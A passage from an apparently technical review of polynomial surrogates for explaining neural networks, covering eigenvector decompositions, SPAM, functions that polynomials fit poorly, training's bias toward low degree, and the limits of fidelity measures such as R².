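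One experiment closely resembles the test case above. The network had to classify images by whether they were similar to either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Its Q had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the required similarity. The coefficients don't reveal this, because they are spread over all pairs of pixels.

Pearce and colleagues also tested whether the eigenvectors affect the network's classifications. They used them to construct patterns that, when added to test images, should make the network classify the images as a chosen digit. The patterns lowered accuracy much more than the same patterns with their pixels shuffled, a kind of control that Belrose and Rigg's test lacked.

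However, the pictures can be misleading when viewed one at a time. In the earlier paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The network does not mistake them for 1s, probably because the top negative eigenvector responds to the horizontal line in a 4 and cancels the effect. Because activations are squared, an image can activate an eigenvector by matching either its positive or its negative pixels, which is why one eigenvector for the digit 1 contained 1s at two different slants. And since the eigenvectors must be at right angles to each other, one visual feature may be divided among several of them.

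Readability also depends on training. The formula is exact whether or not noise is added to the training images, but only the networks trained with noise gave clean pictures. Without it, the eigenvectors put large weights on rarely used pixels near the edge, which suggests overfitting. The researchers judged the pictures readable from their own inspection and did not run an experiment with other people. They acknowledge that their explanations of individual predictions are generally less human-friendly than those of other methods.

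### Interactions in language models

A polynomial in the inputs to a layer inside a language model is hard to interpret, because those inputs are not pixels or words. To find meaningful variables, Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

One example, from a six-layer model, is an output feature that becomes active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. In the layer's quadratic, the large positive coefficients belong to products of a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature. Neither kind has much effect without the other, so the output feature is roughly a product of two variables, negation and negative sentiment.

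The eigenvalues show the same thing less directly. Two stand out, at 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two variables always gives one positive and one negative eigenvalue, since x1x2 = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)². Negative sentiment alone activates both directions about equally, so their contributions cancel, while adding a negation strengthens the positive one. Here the product is easier to understand than the two squares, because the inputs already have meanings.

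Using only the top two eigenvectors also brings back the problem of fidelity, because the full set reproduces the layer exactly but the short version that a person reads is a surrogate. The top two's combined output had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activity, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Even after the best rescaling, it reproduces about 44% of the variance in the first case and 58% in the second.

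In three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters, most features had a correlation above 0.75 with their two-eigenvector approximations, again counting only inputs on which the feature was active. But the correlation depends heavily on the autoencoder. When Pearce and colleagues trained one for 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's error barely changed. The same layer can therefore look simple or complicated depending on which output features are analyzed.

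### Learning the directions directly

The Scalable Polynomial Additive Models (SPAM) of Dubey and colleagues, whose bird classifiers appeared in an earlier section, build in a limited number of directions from the start. The model is

P(x) = b + u1·x + Σ λ2i(u2i·x)² + Σ λ3i(u3i·x)³ + …

and training adjusts the directions u and their weights λ. One of their datasets contains newsgroup posts described by 146,016 word features. A full quadratic would need about 10.7 billion coefficients for squares and products, whereas each direction needs only 146,016 numbers. The coefficient of any product xixj is still available, as twice the sum of λ times the i-th and j-th entries of each quadratic direction.

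Dubey and colleagues take roots of the inputs before multiplying them, so a pairwise term contains √(xixj) instead of xixj. For inputs of 0.5 and 0.6, this gives about 0.55 instead of 0.3, which keeps interactions on the same scale as single variables. But the model is then a polynomial in the roots, not in the original inputs, unless those inputs are always 0 or 1. The slope of √(xixj) in xi also becomes very steep when xi is near zero, so the term's coefficient does not have the meaning described earlier for product terms.

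These are the results on four datasets for the linear baseline, SPAM of degrees 2 and 3, and an ordinary neural network:

| Task | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts (accuracy) | 0.824 | 0.847 | 0.852 | 0.849 |
| iNaturalist birds (accuracy) | 0.393 | 0.461 | 0.468 | 0.458 |
| Household objects (average precision) | 0.192 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.238 |
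| California house values (error, lower is better) | 0.735 | 0.647 | 0.641 | 0.501 |

Most of the improvement comes from degree 2. Dubey and colleagues conclude that pairwise interactions are enough to match neural networks on every dataset except CoverType. For the house values, this is true only of a version that first passes each input through a small neural network, and that version is not a polynomial. On the bird and household-object tasks, a neural network first converts the picture into attributes such as beak shape. The polynomial describes exactly how the model uses these attributes, but not how the network finds them in the picture.

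Dubey and colleagues fitted the model with directions, but in their experiment with readers, described earlier, they multiplied the directions out and showed participants single variables and pairs. The experiment therefore did not test whether people can read directions. The reported accuracy also excludes participants who got their first question wrong, so it probably overstates how well people in general would do.

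### Continued fractions

Some networks are not polynomials but have a formula that converts into one. Puri, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *CoFrNets*, build networks from continued fractions such as

a0 + 1/(a1 + 1/(a2 + …))

where each a is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Such a fraction is a ratio of two polynomials, which can be expanded into a power series, a polynomial with infinitely many terms. Puri and colleagues use the coefficients of the series to measure the influence of variables and their interactions. They recommend algebra software for the expansion because doing it by hand is laborious.

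The simplest case shows the limits of this:

1/(1 + x1 + x2) = 1 − x1 − x2 + x1² + 2x1x2 + x2² − …

The series converges only when x1 + x2 is between −1 and 1. At x1 = x2 = 1, the fraction is ⅓, but the terms up to degree 2 add up to 3. A truncated series is a Taylor polynomial and has the weaknesses described in the previous section. Puri and colleagues also give an exact formula for the slope at any input that does not use the series.

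### How depth raises the degree

As in the Taylor expansions of the previous section, the degree multiplies from layer to layer. A second quadratic layer multiplies the first one's quadratics together, which gives degree 4, and k layers give degree 2ᵏ. With ten inputs, the number of possible monomials grows as follows:

| Quadratic layers | Degree | Possible monomials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66 |
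| 2 | 4 | 1,001 |
| 3 | 8 | 43,758 |
| 4 | 16 | 5,311,735 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,471,442,973 |

Five layers of ten neurons have only 1,100 weights and biases, so the polynomial is a much longer description than the network.

Eigenvectors do not solve this problem. For a network with two bilinear layers, *Weight-based Decomposition* first finds the eigenvectors of the second layer, then treats each as an output of the first layer and decomposes it again. On MNIST, the second layer typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue per digit, so the researchers could concentrate on a few eigenvectors. But the full decomposition of a two-layer network with 300 dimensions has 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit, and every extra layer multiplies this by 300. Pearce and colleagues do not expect the method to scale to large models without improvements.

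Deep polynomial networks can nevertheless be very accurate. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) presents PolyNeXt, a family of image classifiers that use multiplication instead of activation functions. The deepest have nearly 200 layers. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, the best version reached 85.2% accuracy, the same as a conventional network of similar size and design.

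The main PolyNeXt models are not strictly polynomials, because they repeatedly divide by a measure of the size of their own intermediate values. Wang and colleagues also trained versions without these divisions, which use only additions and multiplications after training. The best of these reached 82.7%, compared with 83.9% for the same design with the divisions. The researchers wanted such a network mainly for computing on encrypted data, rather than for readability, because some methods of doing so handle only additions and multiplications efficiently.

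Thirty stacked quadratic layers can produce a polynomial of degree about a billion. PolyNeXt takes 150,528 input numbers, which allow 11.3 billion monomials at degree 2 alone, so nobody could write out or read the full polynomial. An analyst would have to study such a network one layer at a time, as Pearce and colleagues do with language models, and would first have to find out what each layer's inputs represent.

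## Functions that short, low-degree polynomials represent badly

The deep polynomial networks of the previous section have exact formulas that are too long to read. For other networks, a short formula is easy to obtain but may leave out something important. By the Weierstrass approximation theorem of 1885, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any error above zero, some polynomial stays within that error over the whole range. This covers networks with the usual activation functions, which are continuous. But the theorem does not limit the polynomial's degree or number of terms, and some very simple functions need a high degree and many terms.

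### Kinks

ReLU, max(0, x), has a single kink, at x = 0. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the quadratic with the smallest mean squared error is

3/32 + x/2 + 15x²/32

The quadratic has an R² of 98.75%, but it would mislead a reader about how the output changes with x. The output is constant until x reaches 0 and then rises at a constant rate. The quadratic falls until x = −0.53 and then rises at an increasing rate, since its slope is 1/2 + 15x/16, which increases from −0.44 at x = −1 to 1.44 at x = 1. If x were the amount by which a pollutant exceeds its safe level, the formula would not show the safe level. The R² for the slope, calculated in the same way as for the output, is only 70%.

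Restricting the formula to a smaller region helps a great deal for smooth functions, but it does not help if the region contains ReLU's kink. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (Bian and Xie, 2026) gives the usual standard for a good local quadratic, an error of at most a constant times the cube of the region's radius. Halving the radius divides this limit by eight. But ReLU has the same shape at every scale, so halving the range only halves the error, and the best quadratic between −0.01 and 0.01 still has an R² of 98.75%.

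Raising the degree reduces the error only slowly. *Rational approximation of the absolute value function from measurements* (Gosea and Antoulas, 2020) recounts Bernstein's result that the best polynomial of degree n approximates |x| between −1 and 1 with a largest error of about 0.28/n. For ReLU the error is half that, about 0.14/n, because max(0, x) = (x + |x|)/2. An error of 0.01 therefore takes a degree of about 14, and an error of 0.001 takes about 140. If the x inside the ReLU is a weighted sum of ten inputs, a polynomial of degree 14 can have 1,961,256 monomials.

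A low-degree polynomial can often approximate many kinks together more easily than one. The average of 100 ReLU neurons whose thresholds are spaced evenly between −1 and 1 is almost exactly (x + 1)²/4, a quadratic. A kink matters most when a single neuron, or several with the same threshold, has a large influence on the output.

### Jumps

Now take a step function that equals 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. The best cubic for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 is

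1/2 + 45x/32 − 35x³/32

with an R² of 86%. It overshoots, reaching 1.11 at x = 0.65, and falls back to 0.81 at x = 1. If the output is a probability, the cubic gives impossible values and a decline that does not exist. Least-squares fits of higher degree move the overshoot closer to the jump, but its height never falls below about 9% of the jump. Mathematicians call this the Gibbs phenomenon. The Weierstrass theorem does not apply, because the step is not continuous, and any continuous function must be wrong by at least a half somewhere near the jump.

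A network's score is continuous if its activation functions are, though it can rise very steeply. The label that a classifier assigns from that score jumps from one class to another. Fitting a low-degree polynomial to the labels may therefore be harder than fitting one to the score.

### Inputs outside the range

Raising the degree improves the fit to ReLU inside the range but makes it much worse outside. These are the best polynomials of three degrees for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1:

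| Degree | R² between −1 and 1 | Error at the kink | Value at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.75% | 0.094 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 99.69% | 0.059 | −24.3 |
| 6 | 99.88% | 0.043 | 432.2 |

The true value is 3 at x = 3 and 0 at x = −3. The quadratic gives 2.8 at x = −3, an error that the R² column does not reflect. Far from zero, a polynomial's highest power outweighs all its other terms, whereas a ReLU network's output grows at most in proportion to its inputs and a tanh network's output levels off.

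Other surrogates can fail in a similar way. Bian and Xie report that neural networks fitted to the points visited during an optimisation run are reliable only in a bounded neighbourhood. Polynomial errors can grow especially fast outside such a neighbourhood, so anyone who publishes a polynomial surrogate should state the range of each input next to it.

### Many bends

A short polynomial in one variable can change direction only a few times. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial with s terms has at most s − 1 positive zeros. Subtracting a constant adds at most one term, so the graph crosses any horizontal line at most s times for positive x, whatever the degree. A curve that crosses a horizontal line twenty times for positive x therefore needs at least twenty terms.

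Telgarsky (2017), in *Neural networks and rational functions*, uses this rule to show how much more compact a deep network can be than a polynomial. The example starts with a triangle-shaped function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Each further application of the function to its own output doubles the number of peaks, so after ten applications the curve has 512 peaks and crosses the height ½ at 1,024 points. A ReLU network with 20 layers of at most two neurons can compute this zigzag, but every polynomial with fewer than 256 terms has a mean absolute error of at least 1/64. Telgarsky chose the weights by hand, so the result shows what a deep network can represent, not what training usually produces.

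### Dependence on many inputs at once

Parity is the worst case for low-degree polynomials. Let ten inputs each be −1 or 1, with all combinations equally likely, and let the output be their product. Any monomial of degree below ten leaves out at least one input. Flipping that input reverses the sign of the output but does not change the monomial, so the two are uncorrelated. The best polynomial of degree nine or less is the constant 0, which has an R² of zero. Even with unlimited data, a fit using all 176 monomials of degree three or less would explain none of the output's variance, although the function is a single term of degree ten.

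This failure depends heavily on the reference distribution. If each input independently equals 1 with probability 95%, a polynomial of degree 3 can reach an R² of 88%. Usually at most two of the ten inputs are −1, and a low-degree polynomial can fit these cases.

### Many small terms

A low-degree function can also lack a short formula. Suppose a network has 100 independent standard normal inputs and computes the sum of all 4,950 products of two different inputs, each with a random coefficient of 1 or −1. A quadratic represents this function exactly, but every term contributes the same variance, so the best 100 terms reach an R² of only 2%.

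The eigenvectors described in the previous section do not help much either. They reduced the square of a sum to a single direction, but when the signs are random, no direction dominates. Of the 100 eigenvectors, the ten with the largest absolute eigenvalues would keep only about 30% of the variance. No small set of terms or directions represents such a function well.

### What training favours

Several recent studies suggest that neural networks learn low-degree structure first. In simulations from *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (2026), the network learns the constant, linear and quadratic parts of the target function on separate timescales.

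Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, predict the order of learning on real images. Their theory is about kernel regression, which predicts an output from an input's similarity to the training examples, and which very wide networks imitate under some conditions. They approximate what it learns by Hermite polynomials along the principal directions of the data, the directions that describe how the inputs vary. The priority of each polynomial is

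(a coefficient for its degree) × (the variance along each direction, raised to that direction's exponent)

Suppose the coefficient is 1 for degrees 1 and 2, and the variance is 0.5 along one direction and 0.1 along another. The linear term in the first direction has a priority of 0.5, its square has 0.25, and the linear term in the second direction has 0.1, so the square comes before the second linear term. Low degree usually raises a term's priority, and so does wide variation in the data along its direction. Karkada and colleagues proved their approximation in limiting cases for normally distributed data. They also found that MLPs learned polynomials of images from the CIFAR-5m dataset in the predicted order, even when the networks learned their own features instead of behaving like kernel regression.

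Limited data is one reason for this preference. According to *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025), a kernel method with d inputs needs on the order of dᵏ examples to learn a polynomial approximation of degree k. Ignoring constants, 784 inputs would require about 615,000 examples for degree 2 and 482 million for degree 3. MNIST has 60,000 training images. These figures are rough because images vary far more in some directions than in others. Networks that learn features can also learn from fewer examples. In the paper's example, the target depends on about √d features, and learning them takes at least on the order of d^1.5 examples, or about 22,000 for 784 inputs.

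Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, offer a mechanism for deep networks. They study an idealised form of training in which the initial weights are very small and the layers learn one after another. Each layer then works roughly as follows:

1. For every pair of current features, average the product of the two features and the label over the training data. This gives a table with one row and one column per feature.
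2. Keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, along with the direction that has the strongest linear correlation with the label.
3. Pass these directions through a nonlinear function to make new features for the next layer.

Higher-degree correlations have little influence because a randomly initialised neuron barely overlaps with them. If the current features have m degrees of freedom, the typical squared overlap with a fixed component of degree k is about 1/mᵏ. For m = 100, this overlap is one in ten thousand at degree 2 and one in a million at degree 3. Dandi and colleagues tested the procedure on distinguishing animals from vehicles in small photographs. With little data or few training steps, it was more accurate than networks trained layer by layer with gradient descent.

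In this theory, no direction stands out to a layer learning ten-way parity, because every entry in the table of step 1 averages to zero. Parity, the function that low-degree polynomials represent worst, would therefore also be hard to learn with this kind of training. That is a reason to worry less about parity, at least when the inputs are evenly distributed.

However, the theory does not imply that a trained network has low degree in its original inputs. If g = x1x2 + x3x4, the label g + g² has degree 4 in the original inputs. The first layer can find these inputs because the label correlates with squares and products of x1 to x4. Once a layer has computed g, the label is only quadratic in g. Repeating this from layer to layer can produce a very high degree. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related result for residual networks, which add each layer's output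 to its input. Gradient descent can train them to predict a hierarchy of labels whose first level consists of simple functions of the input. The proof assumes that each training example comes with all of its correct labels, so the network does not have to learn the intermediate steps without labels.

None of these studies shows that trained networks are sparse. A principal direction of an image mixes hundreds of pixels, so even a linear term along it has hundreds of coefficients. This helps reconcile the evidence with the view of Marton and colleagues that sparse polynomials are unsuitable for convolutional networks trained on images, although they give no experiment to support it. A quadratic closely fit the small MNIST network that Belrose and Rigg studied, but it was far from sparse. The number of terms is the obstacle for such a network, and the degree may also be an obstacle for deep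 convolutional networks.

When a short, low-degree polynomial represents an image network badly, the most likely reason is that the network's function has many small terms. For networks with a few meaningful inputs, kinks are a more common concern, because the polynomial may fit very well overall but not show a threshold that somebody needs to know. Extrapolation can make any polynomial inaccurate, but analysts can prevent this by not using the formula outside the range of inputs it was fitted to.

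### Splitting the input space

ReLU is exactly 0 for negative x and x for positive x. Any ReLU network can likewise be described exactly with one linear formula for each region of inputs where the same neurons stay active. But a real network can have an enormous number of these regions, so the analyst has to merge them.

Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a student network with a single hidden layer to imitate the original network, the teacher.
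2. Record which of the student's hidden neurons are active for each input, and group inputs with similar patterns into a chosen number of regimes.
3. Fit a linear formula in each regime. A separate linear classifier, the gate, explains which inputs belong to which regime.

The final output is a weighted average of the formulas, and one formula usually has nearly all the weight. Here are the results on three datasets. The linear baseline is a single linear model for all inputs. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks examples, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

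| Dataset | Linear baseline | REALM | Teacher | Regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error, lower is better) | 203.5 | 142.3 | 89.5 | 50 |
| California house values (error, lower is better) | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.515 | 150 |
| Forest types (AUC, higher is better) | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.995 | 30 |

Splitting closes 45% to 70% of the accuracy gap between the linear model and the teacher. It closes 70% for the house values, while the cubic model of Dubey and colleagues closed 40% of the corresponding gap on the same data. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies prepared the data separately. All these figures measure accuracy on the true outcomes, not fidelity to the teacher.

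This makes the explanation much longer. The house-value model has 150 formulas in eight variables, or 1,200 coefficients excluding the constants. A full quadratic in eight variables has 45 coefficients, and a full cubic has 165. The formulas can also contradict one another. The age of the houses has a coefficient of 0.74 in one regime and −0.33 in another, so the reader has to know which regime applies to interpret even the sign. The gate predicts the regime poorly on this dataset, with an AUC of 0.738, compared with at least 0.988 on the other two.

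Fewer regimes are sometimes enough. Cheng and colleagues varied the number of regimes for the bike rentals and got the lowest error, 134.7, with ten. If the network has one or two important thresholds, an analyst could also keep the explanation short by fitting a short quadratic in each of two or three regions.

### Splines

A spline joins polynomial pieces at chosen points, called knots, so it can represent a threshold in a single formula. The simplest building block is a hinge such as max(0, x1 − 0.4). A reader can see from 2 + 3·max(0, x1 − 0.4) that x1 has no effect below 0.4 and raises the output by 3 per unit above it. The formula continues as a straight line beyond the last knot, so its extrapolations grow more slowly than a quadratic's.

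The analyst has to find the knots, which multiplies the number of candidate terms. Ten variables with 20 possible knots each give 200 hinges and 18,000 products of two hinges in different variables. Hinges in single variables also fit a neuron such as max(0, x1 + x2) poorly, because its kink runs diagonally. Allowing weighted sums inside the hinges solves this, but the surrogate is then a small ReLU network.

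### Fractions and general formulas

A rational function, which is one polynomial divided by another, can approximate ReLU with a far lower degree. Newman discovered this in 1964. Take the polynomial

p(x) = (x + 0.639)(x + 0.409)(x + 0.261)(x + 0.167)

and approximate |x| by x times the fraction

(p(x) − p(−x)) / (p(x) + p(−x))

At x = 0.5, p(x) is 0.526 and p(−x) is −0.001, so the fraction is close to 1 and the result is 0.502. At x = −0.5 the two values swap, so the fraction is close to −1 and the result is again 0.502. The fraction switches the result between approximately x and −x. Telgarsky points out that polynomials cannot switch this way, because if they could, they would also approximate ReLU efficiently.

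According to Gosea and Antoulas, the error of the best rational function of degree n for |x| approaches 8·exp(−π√n), and half of this applies to ReLU:

| Largest error for ReLU | Degree of polynomial | Degree of rational function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.000001 | about 140,000 | about 24 |

A lower degree does not make the formula readable, however. Multiplied out, Newman's approximation above becomes

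(1.477x⁴ + 0.158x²) / (x⁴ + 0.754x² + 0.011)

Few people would recognise |x| in this, and no coefficient by itself gives the effect of anything. Combining several neurons raises the degree, because adding fractions means multiplying their denominators. With one input, 25 neurons with approximations of degree 4 can produce a fraction of degree 100. *Rational neural networks* (2020) keeps the approximations short by using rational functions as activation functions. This avoids multiplying everything out, but the result is still a network that needs explaining.

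General symbolic formulas can contain any operation the analyst allows, so they can express ReLU in a single operation if max is allowed. But a larger set of operations makes the search harder, and the resulting formulas can be unwieldy. Marton and colleagues tried symbolic metamodelling, which searches a very flexible family of functions. They left it out of their comparison because it gave poor results on their regression tasks and usually produced very complex formulas whose length they could not restrict. Even when they used symbolic regression with only addition, subtraction and multiplication, the formulas were often too complex to evaluate if they weakened the penalty on length.

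### Polynomials in learned features

The remaining option is to keep the polynomial and change its variables. Ten-way parity has degree 10 in its inputs, but if u is the product of the first five inputs and v the product of the last five, it is uv, which has degree 2. Dandi and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect a trained network's output to be a low-degree function of its features, even when it is a complicated function of the original inputs.

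This moves the difficulty into the features, because a reader of the one-term formula uv still has to find out what u and v are, and each depends on five inputs. The formula can be informative when the features have names, as the bird attributes did in the work of Dubey and colleagues, but features without names are much less useful. For images, Cheng and colleagues apply their linear formulas to features from a convolutional layer rather than to pixels. On MNIST, in the largest regime, the formula kept an average of 2,290 of the 2,304 features, so the explanation was neither short nor in terms that a person already understood.

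## What a close fit to the network does and does not show

A polynomial can avoid all the problems of the previous section and reach a high R². That seems to settle premise 4, that the polynomial stands for the network, but the premise combines four claims:

1. The polynomial gives nearly the same outputs as the network on the reference distribution.
2. It also does so on other inputs.
3. No other short polynomial does equally well.
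4. It mirrors the steps by which the network computes its output.

R² measures only the first. Each of these claims can be true while the next one is false, so each needs its own evidence.

### Correlated inputs

A formula can fit a network closely on the data and still disagree with it elsewhere. Suppose x1 is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and x2 equals x1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The network computes x1x2, and an analyst explains it with x1². The error is x1 times the noise, which has a variance of 0.0033, while the network's output has a variance of 0.0922, so R² is about 96%. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, however, the network gives −1 and the formula gives 1. The data contain no such point because the noise would have to be 20 standard deviations below its mean.

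The formula x1x2 is an interaction between x1 and x2, while x1² does not involve x2. A longer formula can be even more misleading. The formula ½x1² + ½x2² − 0.005 also has no interaction, and its R² is 99.95%, but at the same point it gives 0.995 instead of −1.

Statisticians have long had this trouble with ordinary data. In *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects*, Matuschek and Kliegl (2015) simulated 5,000 observations of an outcome equal to x² plus noise, along with a variable z that had a correlation of 0.7 with x but no effect on the outcome. A regression on x, z and xz gave the product a coefficient of 0.955, fifteen times its standard error. They also reanalysed a survey of how many years of education 7,748 young Americans expected to complete. Mothers' and fathers' education levels had a correlation of 0.67. Their product had a coefficient of 0.017 in a model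 without squared terms and −0.012 with them, both statistically significant. Adding the squared terms raised R² only from 0.197 to 0.208. The negative interaction vanished when they allowed each parent's separate effect to follow a flexible curve. *Interacting With Curves* warns that the usual test for interactions, which assumes linear effects, can have a false-positive rate of 100% in realistic situations.

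Including squares along with products resolves the ambiguity if x2 depends linearly on x1. If x2 depends on x1² instead, x1x2 can behave like x1³. Matuschek and Kliegl conclude that no statistical method can resolve the ambiguity on its own, and that researchers need to control the variables to make them independent. A psychologist can't do this when it would mean assigning parents to children, but an analyst can do it with a network by choosing its inputs freely.

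If a network computed exactly x1x2, a regression that offered both x1² and x1x2 would find the right one, because the network's output contains no noise. Real networks are only roughly polynomial, however, and when two short formulas both leave a few per cent of the variance unexplained, accidents of the sample may decide between them. An analyst can check for this in several ways:

- Refit the polynomial on many random resamples of the data and count how often each term appears. If x1² wins in half of them and x1x2 in the other half, the data do not determine the choice. But every resample has the same correlation, so one wrong term may also win every time.
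- Shuffle the x2 column, run the network on the new combinations and refit. This breaks the correlation. In the example, the R² of x1² falls from 96% to −175%, and the new fit selects x1x2.
- Calculate the four-point difference at inputs close to the data. When x1 and x2 each go from 0.4 to 0.6, it is 0.04 for x1x2 and zero for any formula without an interaction. None of the four points requires noise of more than two standard deviations.

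Shuffling may create combinations of inputs that never occur, and the network's outputs for them may be accidents of training. Increasing the noise from 0.1 to 0.3 is a milder change, but it still lowers the R² of x1² to 75%. The four-point difference avoids most of the problem with shuffling, but it tests only one pair of inputs in one place.

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* discourages highly correlated variables from appearing in the same rule. This makes sense for a model of the world, where an interaction between such variables may be spurious. But a surrogate has to reproduce the network's interactions whether or not they are spurious. The network's training data had the same ambiguity, so if x1 and x2 are highly correlated, finding x1x2 in the network is weak evidence that they interact in the world.

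### Inputs outside the reference distribution

In the first section, doubling the range of the inputs lowered the R² of 4x1 − 3x2x3 from 0.94 to 0.71. Under a milder change, where no kind of input becomes more than twice as common, the mean squared error can at most double. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for explanations that describe a network's internal activity with a set of directions. The mismatch between the directions for the old and new data grows at most in proportion to the change in the average squares and products of the activations. But a close fit guarantees nothing about inputs that the reference distribution never produced, as the extrapolated fits to ReLU showed.

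In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how simplified networks behave on new kinds of input. (This is not the Friedman of Friedman and Popescu.) They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network must find the most recent bracket still open, which it does by comparing lists of numbers from different positions in the sequence. They simplified these lists by keeping only their few most important directions, which they calculated from 1,000 training sequences.

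The simplified network with four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, its predictions often differed from those of the original, which remained almost perfectly accurate. The original closed about 75% of brackets correctly in sequences nested more deeply than any in training. A simplified version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

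Another simplification made each position attend to a single other position. It matched the original network except on the deeply nested sequences, where it was slightly *more* accurate. A simplified network can therefore make the original look worse or better than it is.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained on Java to predict the next character of code. The simplified versions matched the networks less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for names that had occurred earlier in the code. Simplifying one component that copies such names reduced agreement on them to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. There was no such gap on more deeply nested Java code.

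The likely reason is that the strongest features on familiar data are not always the ones a network needs for unfamiliar data. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in an MLP that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four directions.

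None of these simplifications was a polynomial, the networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. But polynomials are likely to fail in the same way, because eigenvector methods also keep the strongest directions, and sparse regression likewise drops terms because they add little variance on the reference distribution.

A polynomial can still track the network on inputs unlike the training data. When Belrose and Rigg removed the directions in their linear formula from images of digits, the network's accuracy fell almost in step with the formula's, although the altered images were unlike any in training. This is good evidence that the formula tracks the network when those directions are erased, but much weaker evidence that it would do so on, say, a new style of handwriting. An analyst who expects a particular change in the inputs should test the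 polynomial on inputs changed in that way.

### Several formulas that fit equally well

Suppose that a network computes x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.1x3 and its inputs are independent with equal variances. The formulas x1 + 0.1x2 and x1 + 0.1x3 both have an R² of 99.0%. R² stays the same if all three inputs vary twice or ten times as widely, so each formula fits the network equally well outside the original range. But someone who saw only the first formula would think that x3 has no effect, and someone who saw only the second would think that x2 has none. If there were ten such minor variables and a formula could include only three of them, 120 formulas would fit equally well.

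Swapping x2 and x3 leaves the network unchanged, so neither accuracy nor brevity gives a reason to prefer one of the two explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this argument about a network with two redundant pathways, either of which is enough to produce the output. An explanation containing only one pathway is as short and accurate as one containing only the other. The paper calls an explanatory task identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the smallest error. If several do, it recommends reporting all of them instead of an arbitrary one.

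For polynomials, the ambiguity comes mainly from the choice of terms. Once the list of monomials is fixed, the best coefficients are normally unique, although strong correlations can leave them poorly determined. A practical approach is to list every formula of the chosen length whose R² is within, say, one percentage point of the best, and to trust only what they have in common. In the example, both formulas contain x1 with a coefficient of 1. This kind of disagreement also occurs outside invented examples: Marton and colleagues' fifteen-input network had two published formulas, and only one of them contained x5.

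### The same outputs from a different computation

A network with two hidden neurons that square their weighted sums can compute x1x2 as

¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)²

The polynomial x1x2 is the only one that gives these outputs for all inputs, but no neuron multiplies x1 by x2. Deleting the second neuron to remove the interaction would leave ¼x1² + ½x1x2 + ¼x2², which has half of the interaction and two new terms.

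*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studies this problem in cross-layer transcoders, which are sparse replacements for a network's MLP layers, used to trace how language models reach their answers. The researchers built a small network by hand whose four inputs, a, b, c and d, are each −1 or 1. Its first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer outputs 1 if both are true. According to the longer account on the forum LessWrong, the transcoder reproduced the network perfectly on all 16 inputs, but it had learned a lookup table that skipped the intermediate step and never used the transcoder's own second layer.

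The exact multilinear polynomial for this network has the same weakness:

¼ − ¼ab − ¼cd + ¼abcd

The expanded polynomial ¼(1 − ab − cd + abcd) is correct on all 16 inputs, and it is the only multilinear polynomial that is, but it does not show the two steps of comparing the inputs within each pair and then combining the results. Factoring it into ¼(1 − ab)(1 − cd) happens to reveal them, but the outputs do not prove that the network works this way. In the comments on the post, one reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two procedures, such as two ways of multiplying, can agree on every input and still be different. Both positions are reasonable, but the reader's suits polynomials better, because a formula from inputs to output has no intermediate steps to get right.

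In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained sparse replacements for a network that computes absolute values. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the replacement devoted a component to recognising that point, although the original network had none. Requiring the replacement to match the network's slopes as well as its outputs largely solved this problem. Olah describes the result as preliminary and has low confidence in it.

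The same idea is easy to apply to polynomials because their slopes are linear in their coefficients, so the analyst can add the network's slopes to the regression as extra data. This would have ruled out x1² in the correlated example, because at x1 = x2 = 0.5 its slopes are 1 and 0, while those of x1x2 are both 0.5. Matching slopes tests whether the formula predicts the effect of changing an input, but it doesn't show how the network computes its output.

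Large models can also make similar predictions but differ sharply in which parts of the input caused them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found this in some cases when it compared models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families on four classification benchmarks to test whether an open model can stand in for a closed one.

### Fidelity and accuracy

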